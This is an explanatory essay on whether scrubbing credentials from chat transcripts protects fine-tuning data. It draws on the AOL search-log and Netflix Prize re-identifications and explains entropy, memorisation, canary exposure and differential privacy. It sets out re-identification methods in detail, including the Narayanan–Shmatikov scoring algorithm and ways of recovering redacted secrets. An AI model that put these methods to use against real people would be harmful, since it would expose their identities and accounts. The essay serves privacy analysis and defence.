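# Is scrubbing credentials from fine-tuning data enough? What the AOL and Netflix re-identifications show

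## What scrubbing removes, and how removed content can come back

Companies that run chat assistants use past conversations to train better ones, and people paste passwords and API keys (strings that let one program log in to another) into those conversations. The usual precaution is scrubbing, in which software searches for sensitive strings and deletes them or replaces them with a marker before training. Suppose a company wants to use a few million transcripts for fine-tuning, which means training an already capable model further on chosen examples, and plans to redact the credentials first. Would that stop anyone from getting them back?

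Scrubbing user data before training on it is an ordinary plan. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April the company would train on the inputs, outputs and code snippets of people who use its coding assistant Copilot on individual plans, unless they opted out, and would apply filters to remove sensitive data. In a companion post, GitHub explained that after it trained on interaction data from Microsoft employees, programmers accepted more of the model's suggestions in several languages. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for its Claude models, in which the company keeps consenting users' chats for five years and filters or obfuscates sensitive data. Neither announcement includes a figure for how much the filters miss. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of conversations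 about code, found that some user prompts contained API keys that were still in use.

In 2006 AOL published search queries and Netflix published film ratings, both with names removed, and outsiders soon matched people to their records. These failures give a reason to doubt that scrubbing credentials from fine-tuning data is enough. But AOL and Netflix left the sensitive content in the data they published, whereas scrubbing credentials removes the sensitive content itself. How far the failures apply to credential scrubbing depends on that difference.

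### Identifiers and credentials

A direct identifier is a value that identifies a person on its own, such as a full name, an email address or an account number. But whether a value identifies someone depends on what third parties and possible attackers already know, according to *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidance for agencies that publish data. Such facts are called background knowledge. A neighbour who knows that you moved house in May and bought a beagle in June can look for both in a file of search queries.

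Re-identification means matching a record without a name to the person it describes. Garfinkel and colleagues' guidance gives the example of a medical file from which a hospital has removed names and patient numbers, leaving test results, room numbers and times. Anyone with a second list of rooms, times and names can join the two and put the names back. Because the hospital cannot know whether such a list exists, the guidance avoids the word "anonymization" almost entirely.

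A credential is a string that grants access: a password, an API key, a private key, or the session token that a website gives a browser after login. Engineers mostly use the word this way, but NIST's *Glossary* calls the string an authentication secret and uses "credential" for the record that ties an identity to a means of logging in. A stolen credential can do damage without the owner's name attached, because anyone who holds a working key can open the account. Unlike a search history, a leaked credential can be revoked so that it no longer works. NIST describes long-term secrets as ones that let an attacker impersonate the user until somebody resets them, and many people never notice that they should.

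### Scrubbing, placeholders and recall

OpenAI illustrates scrubbing with a short email that it ran through Privacy Filter, a small detection model it released for developers to run on their own machines. The email has a greeting, a launch date, a project file number, contact details and a signature. The scrubbed copy replaces these details with placeholders, which are labels in capitals such as PRIVATE_PERSON or ACCOUNT_NUMBER. A placeholder removes the value but leaves its type, so a reader can still tell that the email contained an account number and, from the untouched words, that somebody is planning a product launch in the second quarter. The sender and the recipient get the same label. Pseudonyms would instead give each person a different substitute, which keeps all of one person's records together and, as Garfinkel and colleagues warn, often makes re-identification easier.

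Privacy Filter has a separate class for passwords and API keys. Other developers run two tools in sequence. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of programmers' sessions with coding agents, used Microsoft's Presidio to find names, email addresses and phone numbers, and then TruffleHog to find API keys, access tokens and database addresses. Tools like TruffleHog can often recognise a pasted credential by its form. In the *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), which comes from sessions with a security agent, the most common leak is a block of lines copied from a configuration file, each line giving a service's name and then its key. The published example hides most of each key but keeps the opening characters, which still show which company issued it.

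Recall is the share of the sensitive strings in a text that a detector finds. A detector that catches 980 of 1,000 passwords has a recall of 98% and leaves 20 in the text. OpenAI reports a recall of 98.04% for Privacy Filter on a public benchmark of personal data, with a precision (the share of flagged strings that really were sensitive) of 94.04%. The benchmark covers personal data in general, so 98.04% is not a recall for credentials, which OpenAI tests separately. Computing recall on a text also requires someone to mark every secret in it first, and nobody has done that for a company's own few million transcripts.

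Scrubbing the fine-tuning data also cleans only one copy of it. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe how a key that a user pastes into an agent's prompt can end up in the conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. They work for a company that sells a credential vault, so they have a commercial interest in raising the alarm, but the list is easy to check against how such systems work. They also concede that keys still need to be rotated (replaced with new ones) even with their vault.

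### How much uncertainty a redaction leaves

Deleting a string protects it only if nobody can work it out again. Entropy measures how hard that is. NIST defines it as the amount of uncertainty an attacker faces in determining a secret, and counts it in bits. A fair coin has two equally likely outcomes and therefore one bit. A four-digit code that a machine draws evenly has 10,000 possibilities, and log2 of 10,000 is about 13.3 bits. Each further bit doubles the number of candidates. Where the possibilities are not equally likely, the general formula, which NIST's *Entropy* page also states, weights each by its probability:

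$$H(X) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

Suppose a placeholder replaces a four-digit code in a chat. If the code was random, 10,000 candidates remain, or 13.3 bits of entropy. If the user wrote earlier that the code is a twentieth-century birth year, 100 candidates remain, or 6.6 bits. If the user wrote that it matches the last four digits of a phone number that is still in the chat, the phone number reveals the code and the entropy is zero.

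A machine-generated API key of 32 characters, each drawn uniformly from 62 letters and digits, has about 190 bits of entropy, so ordinary remarks in a conversation can't make it guessable. It can come back only through a copy that the scrubber missed, that is in a log, or that a model retained. Passwords fall between the code and the key. People choose them to be memorable, so they usually have much less entropy than their length suggests, and the surrounding text may well contain the pet's name or birthday used to make them.

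### Training on chats

A model could retain a copy because of how training treats each part of a conversation. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, describe the common arrangement. Each example starts with a system message, which holds general instructions, then has the user's message and then the assistant's reply. The system and user messages are the input, x. The reply is the target text, y, which the model trains to predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a reply of T tokens, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

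$$\text{loss} = -\big[\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token of the reply, given the input and the reply so far. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The sum covers only the reply's tokens, so if a user pastes a password and the reply never repeats it, the loss doesn't include the model's predictions of that password.

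Computing the loss only on the assistant's replies gives some protection, though less than it seems. As Schwarzschild and colleagues point out, the input still affects the predictions and, through them, the updates to the weights. Replies can also repeat credentials. A user who asks why a script fails will often get back the whole corrected script with the key still in it, which puts the key in the target text.

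Developers can also change the rule that only the reply counts toward the loss. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, fine-tuned 525 models with different weights on the prompt and the reply. The conventional weights, zero for the prompt and one for the reply, were not the best on average for any of their 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the best weights improved scores by about 6.55%. The study measured quality and did not test for leaks, but its result gives developers a reason to train on the user's words as well. They may also do so by accident. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, part of a widely used fine-tuning library, the loss covers only the reply by default when the data come as pairs of prompt and completion, but developers have to turn this setting on when the data come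 as whole conversations.

Memorisation is a model's retention of a specific training string that it could not have worked out from general patterns. A model that completes a stranger's API key has memorised it, but one that completes "the capital of France is" has not memorised anything in this sense. A test for memorisation has to leave the secret out of the prompt, because otherwise the model may be copying it. *TRAP* (2026) does this with a closed-book evaluation, which withholds the source document and gives the model only the instruction and the opening words, so that a correct completion has to come from memory.

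Researchers seldom know which real secrets a corpus contains, so they plant made-up ones, called canaries, in the training data and test whether the finished model reproduces them. A model can favour the true secret without ever printing it, so Schwarzschild and colleagues also compute exposure. They have the model score all N candidates, find the rank r of the true one, and calculate log2(N) − log2(r). With 10,000 four-digit codes, a true code has an exposure of 13.29 bits at rank 1, 6.64 at rank 100, and 1 at rank 5,000, which is about where chance would put it. The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates. For longer codes with 2^43 possible values, they ranked the true code against 19,999 decoys, so the top score of 14.29 means only that it beat those decoys.

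### Differential privacy

Scrubbing depends on someone recognising a secret. Differential privacy does not. It is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the output of a computation, whatever the record contains. Take a randomised procedure M, which might be the whole training run, with the finished weights as its output. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in a single record, and S any set of possible outputs. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

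$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

With a small ε (epsilon), nobody can tell much from the output about whether a given transcript was in the data. Including the transcript can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and almost 3,000 at ε = 8, plus a small extra allowance, δ (delta). For a long random key, δ matters more than ε. A model trained without the key has practically no chance of producing it, and multiplying that chance by 3,000 still leaves it negligible, but a δ of one in a million permits a chance of one in a million.

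Developers usually meet the definition of differential privacy by adding random noise, which reduces accuracy. Garfinkel and colleagues stress that the method limits the risk but does not eliminate it. The protection also depends on what counts as one record. If each conversation is a record and a user pastes the same key into five of them, the limit for that key loosens from ε to 5ε when δ is zero. *WildCode Revisited* found users who repeated a key across conversations.

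### Who might recover something, and what

Three people stand in quite different positions towards a scrubbed corpus and the model that a company trains on it.

- **The corpus reader** has the transcripts: an employee, a contractor who labels data, or anyone at all after a release or a leak. This person sees the placeholders, all the text around them, and every credential the detector missed, and needs no model.
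- **The query user** can only type prompts into the finished model and read what comes out. Whatever this person learns about the corpus has to come through the model.
- **The weights holder** has the model file itself, perhaps because the company published it or because someone stole it. This person can do all that the query user does, with no limit on attempts and nobody watching, and can also read off the probability of any candidate string, which is what an exposure ranking needs.

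They might recover the text's author, its subject (such as an illness, an employer or a system with a fault in it), or the redacted string. Statisticians have an older, similar division. Garfinkel and colleagues list identity disclosure, where a released file shows who a record belongs to; attribute disclosure, where it reveals something sensitive about that person; and inferential disclosure, where it lets someone estimate a value more accurately than before. The redacted birth year with 100 candidates left would be inferential disclosure.

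The combinations carry different risks, and a defence against one may not help against another. In 1,758 sessions of the *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, 0.76% of the total, users had pasted internal hostnames, names of storage folders or customers' subdomains. A tool that looks for credentials isn't designed to remove these, so a corpus reader could learn whose system the user was working on even if the key to it stayed hidden. Revoking the key would not undo that disclosure. AOL and Netflix faced only corpus readers, since there was no model to query, and those readers first recovered the author's identity.

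## 2006: AOL releases search queries with the names removed

On 31 July 2006 the internet company AOL put three months of its customers' web searches on a new research site, where anyone could download them. AOL's read-me file, *500k User Session Collection* (2006), reports 21,011,340 new queries from 657,426 user IDs between 1 March and 31 May, or about 32 per ID. AOL hoped that researchers would use them to study personalised search and how people reword their queries. The company sorted the data by user and then by time, with up to five fields per line.

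| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| AnonID | A number in place of the customer's username |
| Query | The words the customer typed, with the letter case changed and most punctuation removed |
| QueryTime | The date and time of the search, to the second |
| ItemRank | The position of the result the customer clicked, if any |
| ClickURL | The website of that result, cut down to its domain |

AOL cut web addresses to their domains, so a reader could see that someone had visited a hospital's site but not which page. It did almost nothing else to the content. AOL warned in the read-me that the queries were "not filtered to remove any content", but it was warning about pornography and didn't mention that people might have typed their own names or addresses. *AOL Takes Down Site With Users' Search Data* (Nakashima, *Washington Post*, 2006) quotes AOL's spokesman as saying that a technician had posted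 the data without showing it to the company's privacy department.

### From user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold

Nine days after the release, the *New York Times* named one of the searchers. *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) describes how the reporters traced one user's queries to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. Her hundreds of searches included one for landscapers in Lilburn, several for people with the surname Arnold, and one for homes sold in the Shadow Lake subdivision of Gwinnett County. These suggested her town and family, and narrowed her location to a few streets. The reporters then contacted Arnold and read her some of the searches, and she confirmed that they were hers.

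The log did not contain Arnold's address, so the reporters needed other data to find her. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, sent a complaint to the US government that month. EFF's *Request for Investigation and Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2006) describes the newspaper as combining AOL's data with other public data. Neither document lists which records the reporters used, but a telephone directory would have been enough for most of the work. Lilburn had roughly 11,000 residents, so knowing the town narrows the candidates from 300 million Americans (28 bits of uncertainty) to 11,000 (about 13 bits). If one American in 2,000 has the surname Arnold, the town would have five or six Arnolds by chance, and knowing the subdivision could distinguish between them. One of the reporters told John Battelle, a writer on the search industry, that finding Arnold had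 been easy, according to Battelle Media's *NYT Finds An AOL Searcher* (2006).

Arnold was not an isolated case, but nobody established what share of the 657,426 users an outsider could have identified. The reporters could choose whichever user looked easiest to trace, which is simpler than finding a particular person. Some users would have been much harder to trace. When researchers later built the *AOL Dataset for Browsing History and Topics of Interest* from the logs, they found people who had visited only one website in the three months, and one user with 150,802 visits. AOL's spokesman told the *Times* that he knew of no other identifications so far, though several bloggers claimed to have made some. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, reported in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2006) that it had identified one person who was probably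 a child, and had worked out another person's home address, telephone number and medical situation.

In Nakashima's article, the spokesman also argued that search terms alone make identification difficult because people type in their friends' names and addresses. That is a fair objection, and Arnold's log shows why. She had searched for several illnesses, but she told the reporters that she looked up medical conditions for worried friends. The reporters knew the searches were hers only because she confirmed it. A less careful reader could have identified her correctly and still wrongly concluded that she was seriously ill.

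### The number that joined the searches

Many people might search for a landscaper in Lilburn or for someone named Arnold, but together these queries identified one person because AOL had filed them under the same number. CBS News' *AOL Ousts Technology Chief* gives the example of a person who searches for their own name to see what the web has on them, looks for nearby pizzerias a few days later, and then checks the price of a prescription drug. The name, neighbourhood and medicine all end up in one record.

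AOL had also posted a file on the same site containing 20,000 queries drawn at random from its search traffic in autumn 2004. A random sample that small from millions of searches will seldom include many from the same person, so a reader who found a name in one query would usually learn little about that person's other searches. In the 2006 file, a number linked each user's searches, so a reader who found a name could also see three months of that person's searches.

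The timestamps gave outsiders another way to identify users. The World Privacy Forum pointed out that the websites people clicked through to keep their own logs. If a customer reached a shop's site from an AOL search and signed in, the shop could look in AOL's file for a click to its domain at the same second, find the user number, and read the customer's other searches in the file. This is the same kind of match as in the hospital example. The group did not report anyone doing this, but a site would need only its ordinary logs and AOL's file.

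People who knew a searcher could also use that knowledge to find the person's record. In the complaint's example, a teacher asks a student to research an unusual subject. The teacher can look for that subject in the file and then see the student's other searches under the same number, even if the record contains no obvious identifier. AOL could have reduced these risks by giving each person a new number every day, but this would have prevented researchers from studying a person's searches over several weeks. Later researchers tried to make query logs safer with hashing, grouping and noise.

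### Identity numbers in the queries

AOL's other mistake was to leave direct identifiers and credentials in the text. People had typed in full names, passwords, card numbers and US Social Security numbers, which criminals can use to open accounts in someone else's name. Someone could misuse these after reading a single line, without linking several searches.

Analysts soon began counting the apparent Social Security numbers in the data, but their totals differ. On 7 August, Walsh (2006) reported 260 matches for a Social Security number pattern in *Details on AOL search log disclosure*, a message to a mailing list about data breaches. He was replying to an analyst who had found 191, including repeat searches. Dark Reading's *Users Outraged by AOL Gaffe* reported that a security firm had counted 223. The EFF found 175 searches from 106 users. *Privacy and Search Engine Data* (2006), by the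 law professor Anita Ramasastry, mentions claims of "over 100" numbers, which would fit the EFF's count of users but may have come from another source.

These are counts of strings that look like Social Security numbers, not of confirmed ones. The patterns look for three digits, two digits and four digits with hyphens or spaces between them, and a part number or a court file number can have the same format. Walsh's pattern ruled out some impossible values, such as numbers beginning with 000, but a Social Security number has no check digit, so a program can't tell from the digits alone whether the government ever issued it. Only 22 of Walsh's 260 matches also contained the word "social".

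Even a real number may not belong to the person who typed it. Walsh noticed that many of those 22 searches were plainly attempts to look up a particular person, often with an address and date of birth, and that person might never have used AOL. Walsh's pattern also required a space or a hyphen between the groups of digits, so it would have missed any number typed as nine digits in a row. The 260 matches therefore included some false ones and probably left out some real numbers, and it is hard to say which error was larger.

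The figures for card numbers are even less reliable. Ramasastry repeated claims of dozens or perhaps hundreds. The security firm found about 70 candidates, but only four were valid. Unlike a Social Security number, a card number has a check digit that a program can calculate from the other digits, so an analyst can discard most false matches without contacting a bank. The blog post *AOL search records 'research'* also gives a count of four, but its author called the pattern crude, and the agreement may be a coincidence.

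The totals are small, but the same blog post describes one search that appeared to contain a person's full name, address, date of birth, Social Security number and driving licence number. Passwords are harder to count because they have no standard format. The World Privacy Forum found many searches containing them, including passwords for accounts at financial institutions.

### Withdrawal, dismissals and lawsuits

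AOL took the data down within a week. Its spokesman said the company posted the queries on 31 July and removed them on the evening of Sunday 6 August, according to *AOL Leaked Search Queries*, a trade-press report. Other accounts give ten days, probably because they count the whole research site, which the World Privacy Forum says was online from about 28 July to 7 August.

AOL acted too late to stop the file from spreading. Arrington noted in *AOL Proudly Releases Massive Amounts of Private Data* (2006) that on the Sunday evening the file remained available for a while after AOL removed the page describing it, and that at least one copy was already on another site. A blogger whose post Forno forwarded in *AOL Releases Search Logs from 500,000 Users* (2006) guessed that about 1,000 people had the file. By 8 August it was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and by 9 August people could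 search it by keyword or user number on websites unconnected to AOL. Researchers were still using the logs after Google proposed Topics, its ad-targeting system, in 2022.

AOL apologised and called the release a "screw up". It fired two employees, whom an anonymous source in the CBS News story identified as the researcher who had posted the data and that person's supervisor. The chief technology officer left at the same time, which InformationWeek's *Two Fired, CTO Resigns After AOL Foul-Up* describes as a resignation. AOL declined to confirm that the release was the reason.

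The EFF complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, on 14 August, and the World Privacy Forum followed two days later, according to Computerworld's *Privacy group files FTC complaint against AOL* (2006). Both groups argued that AOL had misled its customers by not disclosing in its privacy policy that it might publish their searches. They asked the agency to make AOL notify the people affected. Although outsiders could identify some of the searchers, AOL's spokesman said the company could not notify them because it had "no way of identifying" the accounts, according to *EFF Goes After AOL*. He had told the *Times* that the data came from a system for internal researchers that did not record usernames.

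Customers also brought a first class action in California, alleging that the data included passwords, card numbers and Social Security numbers. AOL did not contest that the release had happened. A judge dismissed the case in 2007 because AOL's member agreement required customers to bring disputes in Virginia. The Ninth Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, reversed that decision.

A second suit, filed in a Virginia federal court in September 2011, ended in a settlement. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2012), a customer who believed in good faith that the file contained their searches could claim $50, or $100 if somebody outside AOL had identified them or could do so with reasonable certainty. Anyone with larger losses could go to arbitration. AOL admitted no wrongdoing and capped total payments at $5 million, which would have come to less than $8 each if all 657,426 accounts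 had produced a claim.

A judge gave the settlement final approval on 24 May 2013, almost seven years after the release. Bloomberg Law's *Court OKs $7.3 Million Class Settlement With AOL* (2013) puts the lawyers' fees and costs at $931,242.52, which with the cap comes to under $6 million, well short of the $7.3 million in the headline. The parties advertised the settlement in magazines and newspaper supplements. AOL also agreed to help identifiable customers ask other websites to take down their queries, but it did not have to sue websites that refused.

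### What a credential scrubber would have fixed

If AOL had run a credential detector over the queries before publishing them, it would have caught many of the card numbers. A detector that also looked for identity numbers would have caught most Social Security numbers in the usual format. Removing these numbers would have helped, because a single query containing one was enough to cause harm. Passwords would have been harder to detect, as they still are in the chat logs that companies now scrub.

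AOL would also have had to run the detector before it changed the case and stripped the punctuation, because case and punctuation help a program recognise a secret. Those changes did protect passwords slightly, by accident. The published copy of an eight-letter password did not show which letters were capitals, which left at most 256 possibilities, or 8 bits. Someone could try all of them quickly unless the website limited the number of attempts.

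A scrubber would have changed very few of the queries. The EFF counted 8,457 searches that appeared to contain telephone numbers, 10,835 with street addresses and 278 with ID numbers for MySpace, a social network. With the 175 apparent Social Security numbers, that makes at most 19,745 searches, less than one in a thousand. The EFF called its analysis preliminary, and its patterns must have missed some, but a tool that found ten times as many would still have left about 99% of the queries unchanged.

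None of the searches that led to Thelma Arnold contained a credential. A tool that also removed names would have deleted the surname Arnold but might well have kept the place names Lilburn and Shadow Lake. Removing every place name would have made her harder to find, but her remaining searches would still have been linked to each other, and researchers would have lost the local searches that many people make. Chat transcripts have the same problem even without ID numbers, because a conversation keeps one person's messages together.

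The World Privacy Forum found a user whose case involved both of AOL's mistakes. They had copied part of a password-reminder email into the search box, including their name and password details. A scrubber that removed the password would have protected the account but left the name. From the name and the other searches under the same number, the group worked out the person's telephone number, home address, medical problems and doctor.

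## 2006–2010: Netflix Prize ratings are matched to people

On 2 October 2006, eight weeks after AOL withdrew its search logs, the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software, Cinematch. It published real ratings for contestants to work with. Each entry had a subscriber number, a film, a score from one to five stars and a date, with no free text where a customer could have typed a name, a home town or a password. Two computer scientists at the University of Texas, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, nevertheless worked out how to find a particular person's record.

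The file contained 100,480,507 ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 subscribers, or about 209 ratings each. According to Netflix's (2006) contest rules, the subscribers were randomly chosen and the ratings date from October 1998 to December 2005. Netflix had replaced customer IDs with random numbers, but each subscriber kept the same number, so a person's ratings could be linked to each other, as a person's searches could in AOL's file.

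Netflix had thought about privacy more than AOL had. It said on the contest website that the data included no customer information that should be kept private. It explained that it had removed everything that identified customers, published less than a tenth of its data, and "perturbed" the data by deliberately altering some values. Netflix wrote that even people who knew all their own ratings and dates "probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data", and that finding them would hardly be a privacy problem because they already knew what they had watched. It did not discuss someone who knows a few of another person's ratings and wants to see the rest.

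### Scoring every record against a few facts

*Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) gives the example of an attacker who chats with an employee about films and then, as the employee's boss, looks for them in the Netflix file. The boss remembers some titles and roughly what the employee thought of them and when they saw them, but may have some of this wrong.

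The algorithm gives every record in the file a score for how well it fits this background knowledge. With the minus signs and absolute values that the printed formula omits, the score is

$$\text{Score} = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{\log n_i}\left(e^{-|\rho_i-\rho'_i|/1.5} + e^{-|d_i-d'_i|/30}\right)$$

The sum runs over the films the attacker knows about. For film i, n is the number of subscribers who rated it, ρ and d are the star rating and date the attacker believes are correct, and ρ′ and d′ are those in the record. Perfect matches on stars and date each add 1 inside the brackets. Each term shrinks as the difference grows, so a date 30 days off adds 0.37. A film missing from the record adds nothing. The fraction in front gives rare films more weight, because knowing that someone has seen an obscure film narrows the search far more than knowing they have seen a hit.

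The algorithm then accepts the highest-scoring record only if its lead over the runner-up is more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores (a measure of how widely they spread). Otherwise it returns no match. Narayanan and Shmatikov call this lead, measured in standard deviations, the eccentricity.

Suppose a colleague mentions three films: a blockbuster that 163,000 subscribers rated, a foreign drama that 3,000 rated, and a documentary that 55 rated. With natural logarithms, the films' weights are 0.083, 0.125 and 0.250. The file has three candidate records.

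| Film | What the colleague said | Record A | Record B | Record C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster | 4 stars, 10 March | 3 stars, 16 March | 4 stars, 10 March | 4 stars, 9 April |
| Foreign drama | 5 stars, 1 June | 5 stars, 4 June | Not rated | 4 stars, 1 July |
| Documentary | 2 stars, 20 June | 2 stars, 26 June | Not rated | Not rated |
| **Score** | | **0.80** | **0.17** | **0.22** |

Record A is off by one star and six days on the blockbuster, which adds 0.083 × (0.51 + 0.82), or 0.11, to its score. The drama adds 0.24 and the documentary 0.45, for a total of 0.80. That is 0.58 more than record C's score. The standard deviation of the three scores is 0.29, so A leads by 2.0 standard deviations and the algorithm accepts it.

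If the colleague had mentioned only the blockbuster, record B would have come first, because it matches perfectly on that film. In the real file, dozens of people would probably have given such a popular film four stars on the same day, so their scores would have tied and the algorithm would have returned no match.

Narayanan and Shmatikov chose the constants 1.5 and 30 by trying values until they got the best results on this dataset. Tuning this way would normally make a method look better than it is. They reply that a real attacker would also tune the constants, which is fair, but the same values may not suit other data.

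### Why three films can act as a name

At least 55 people rated each film in the example, so the films identify someone only in combination. Picking one subscriber out of 480,189 takes 18.9 bits. Knowing that the person rated the blockbuster narrows the pool to about a third of subscribers, which gives 1.6 bits. The drama gives 7.3 bits and the documentary 13.1, for a total of 22. Narayanan and Shmatikov warn against adding up films this way because tastes overlap, and people who look for obscure documentaries may also like foreign dramas. But the total leaves out the stars and dates, which supply further bits. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) trace the principle of identifying people by combined attributes back at least 60 years in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*.

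Matching works on film ratings because the data are sparse. In a table with a row for each subscriber and a column for each film, about 99% of the cells would be empty. Two people who each rate 209 of the 17,770 films seldom rate the same ones. Narayanan and Shmatikov measure the similarity of two records as the number of films on which they agree, divided by the number of films that either person rated. Two subscribers with 200 ratings each would have to share at least 134 films to have a similarity above 0.5. For the vast majority of subscribers, no other record in the file was that similar, even when the researchers ignored stars and dates and compared only which films people had rated.

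Netflix could not have fixed this by deleting the obscure films. Few people rate any one of them, but together they make up most of such a dataset. Outside the 500 most-rated films, 99% of subscribers had rated at least one film, 90% at least five and 80% at least ten.

Netflix could not have known in advance which columns could identify subscribers. A hospital can guess that outsiders might know a patient's postcode and date of birth. But one subscriber's colleague might know they watched a documentary, and another's sister might know about a horror series, so any film's column could identify someone.

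### How many facts an attacker needs

Narayanan and Shmatikov also proved a worst-case bound on the number of facts an attacker needs. The proof uses a simpler algorithm that scores each record by its worst-fitting fact, so one clear mismatch rules a record out. The attacker's facts must be a random selection from the target's record, and all of them must be roughly right.

Take a stranger whose record agrees with the target's on less than a share 1 − δ of the target's films. The chance that it agrees on one randomly chosen fact is below 1 − δ, and the chance that it agrees on all m facts is at most about (1 − δ) to the power m. With N records in the file, the chance that any such stranger survives is at most N times that. If the attacker wants this to be no more than ε, the number of facts has to satisfy

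$$m \ge \frac{\log N - \log \varepsilon}{-\log(1-\delta)}$$

For Netflix, N is 480,189. If the attacker accepts a 5% risk (ε = 0.05) and wants to rule out everyone who agrees with the target on less than 95% of films (δ = 0.05), the bound is 314 facts. The average subscriber had rated 209 films, so this guarantee is no use against most of them.

Sparsity lowers the number. If almost nobody has a similarity above 0.5 with anyone else, the attacker only needs to rule out strangers who agree on less than about 55% of the target's films, and the same formula gives 27. The argument has a small gap, because someone who had rated thousands of films could agree with a light user on all of that user's films and still have a low similarity score. But they would also need to have given similar star ratings at about the same times, which is unlikely.

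In practice the attacker needed far fewer than 27. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested the weighted algorithm by picking a random record from the file, taking a few of its ratings and dates, adding errors, and checking whether the algorithm found the record.

| What the attacker knows | Records that the algorithm singled out |
|---|---|
| 8 ratings, of which 2 may be completely wrong, with dates up to 14 days out | 99% |
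| 2 ratings, with dates up to 3 days out | 68% |
| 8 films outside the 500 most rated, of which 6 are right, with no dates | 84% |

The bound is so much higher because it allows for the worst case, in which all 480,188 strangers agree with the target on just under 55% of their films. Real strangers agree on far less, especially when dates are compared too. If they agreed on 5%, the formula would give a bound of six facts. In *Provable De-anonymization of Large Datasets with Sparse Dimensions*, Datta, Sharma and Sinha later proved theorems about a variant of the algorithm to explain why such attacks succeed on some databases.

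When the algorithm could not single out a record, it still greatly reduced the number of likely candidates. In the test with two ratings, the attacker needed only about 3 more bits of information to identify a subscriber among the remaining 32%, like choosing among eight equally likely people. An attacker could often find that information elsewhere. In some tests, knowing how many films the target had rated, to within 50%, more than doubled the chance of success.

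Without dates, two films were no longer enough to identify a subscriber. The 84% in the table depends on the attacker knowing several less popular films, and it covers only the 80% to 90% of subscribers who had rated eight such films. The test also requires the attacker to know the exact star ratings, which people seldom mention when they talk about a film.

### Testing Netflix's reasons

Netflix had argued that the data were safe because it had removed identifying information, and it seems to have done this carefully. An earlier version of the paper, *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008), notes that Netflix had apparently also left out ratings that subscribers had made public on its own website. But the re-identification algorithm never uses a name or an address. A credential scrubber would not have helped either, because the file contained no credentials.

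Publishing only a sample gave more protection. Netflix had about four million subscribers at the end of 2005, and the file covered 480,189 people, or roughly one in eight. Sampling protected the rest from this attack, but not the people in the file. It also created a risk of false matches, because an attacker might find a record that resembled the target's when the target's own record was not published. To test this, the researchers gave the algorithm facts about a record, deleted the record, and ran the algorithm again. Given enough facts, it usually found the record the first time and returned no match the second time, so an attacker could usually tell whether the target was in the file.

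The sample may not have been as random as Netflix described. Narayanan and Shmatikov expected a random sample to have steadily fewer subscribers as the number of ratings rose, since most people rate few films. Instead they found a break at around 20 ratings. They guessed that Netflix had sampled from people with more than 20 ratings and then deleted some of their ratings. Sampling this way would have made the file easier to attack, since there is more for others to know about people who rate more films.

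Netflix's last argument was that it had perturbed the data. According to the rules, it had deleted some ratings, inserted others and changed some dates to "prevent certain inferences being drawn about the Netflix customer base". That sounds more like protecting business information than protecting individuals. The rules also state that Cinematch's prediction error was the same on the altered data as on the original, to four decimal places.

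To estimate how much noise Netflix had added, the researchers asked some acquaintances for their Netflix histories and found two of these people in the file. Netflix had altered at most 1 of 306 ratings (0.3%) in one record and 5 of 229 (2.2%) in the other. The true numbers may be lower, because the two people may have changed some ratings themselves after Netflix copied the data. Two people are a tiny sample, and the researchers had no way to count altered dates or deleted ratings. But the algorithm still worked when two of eight facts were wrong, so Netflix would have had to alter far more than 2% of ratings to stop it.

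The algorithm treats a rating that Netflix altered the same way as one the attacker misremembered, because both appear as a difference between what the attacker believes and what the record shows. Narayanan and Shmatikov conjectured, but did not prove, that enough noise to defeat the attack would also make the data useless for predicting ratings. Whether they were right became one of the questions in a long dispute about whether anyone can release such data safely.

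### The match against IMDb

In the tests so far, the attacker's knowledge came from the Netflix file itself. To test the attack with outside knowledge, the researchers used the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people publicly post reviews and ratings, often under their own names. IMDb's terms restrict automated copying, so they used data from only about 50 users.

The IMDb data were messy because Netflix didn't stock some of the films, some users had commented without giving a rating, and many had rated films at different times on the two sites. Even so, the algorithm found two people whose best match led the next candidate by 28 and 15 standard deviations. The first match came mainly from the ratings and the second mainly from the dates. For nearly all the other users, the lead was no more than 2 standard deviations.

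In *Anonymity of Netflix Prize Dataset Broken* (2007), the editor of the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets pointed out that the researchers had strong matches for only two people, who had unusual ratings of less popular films. The editor concluded that the method might expose a very few subscribers but was far from exposing them all.

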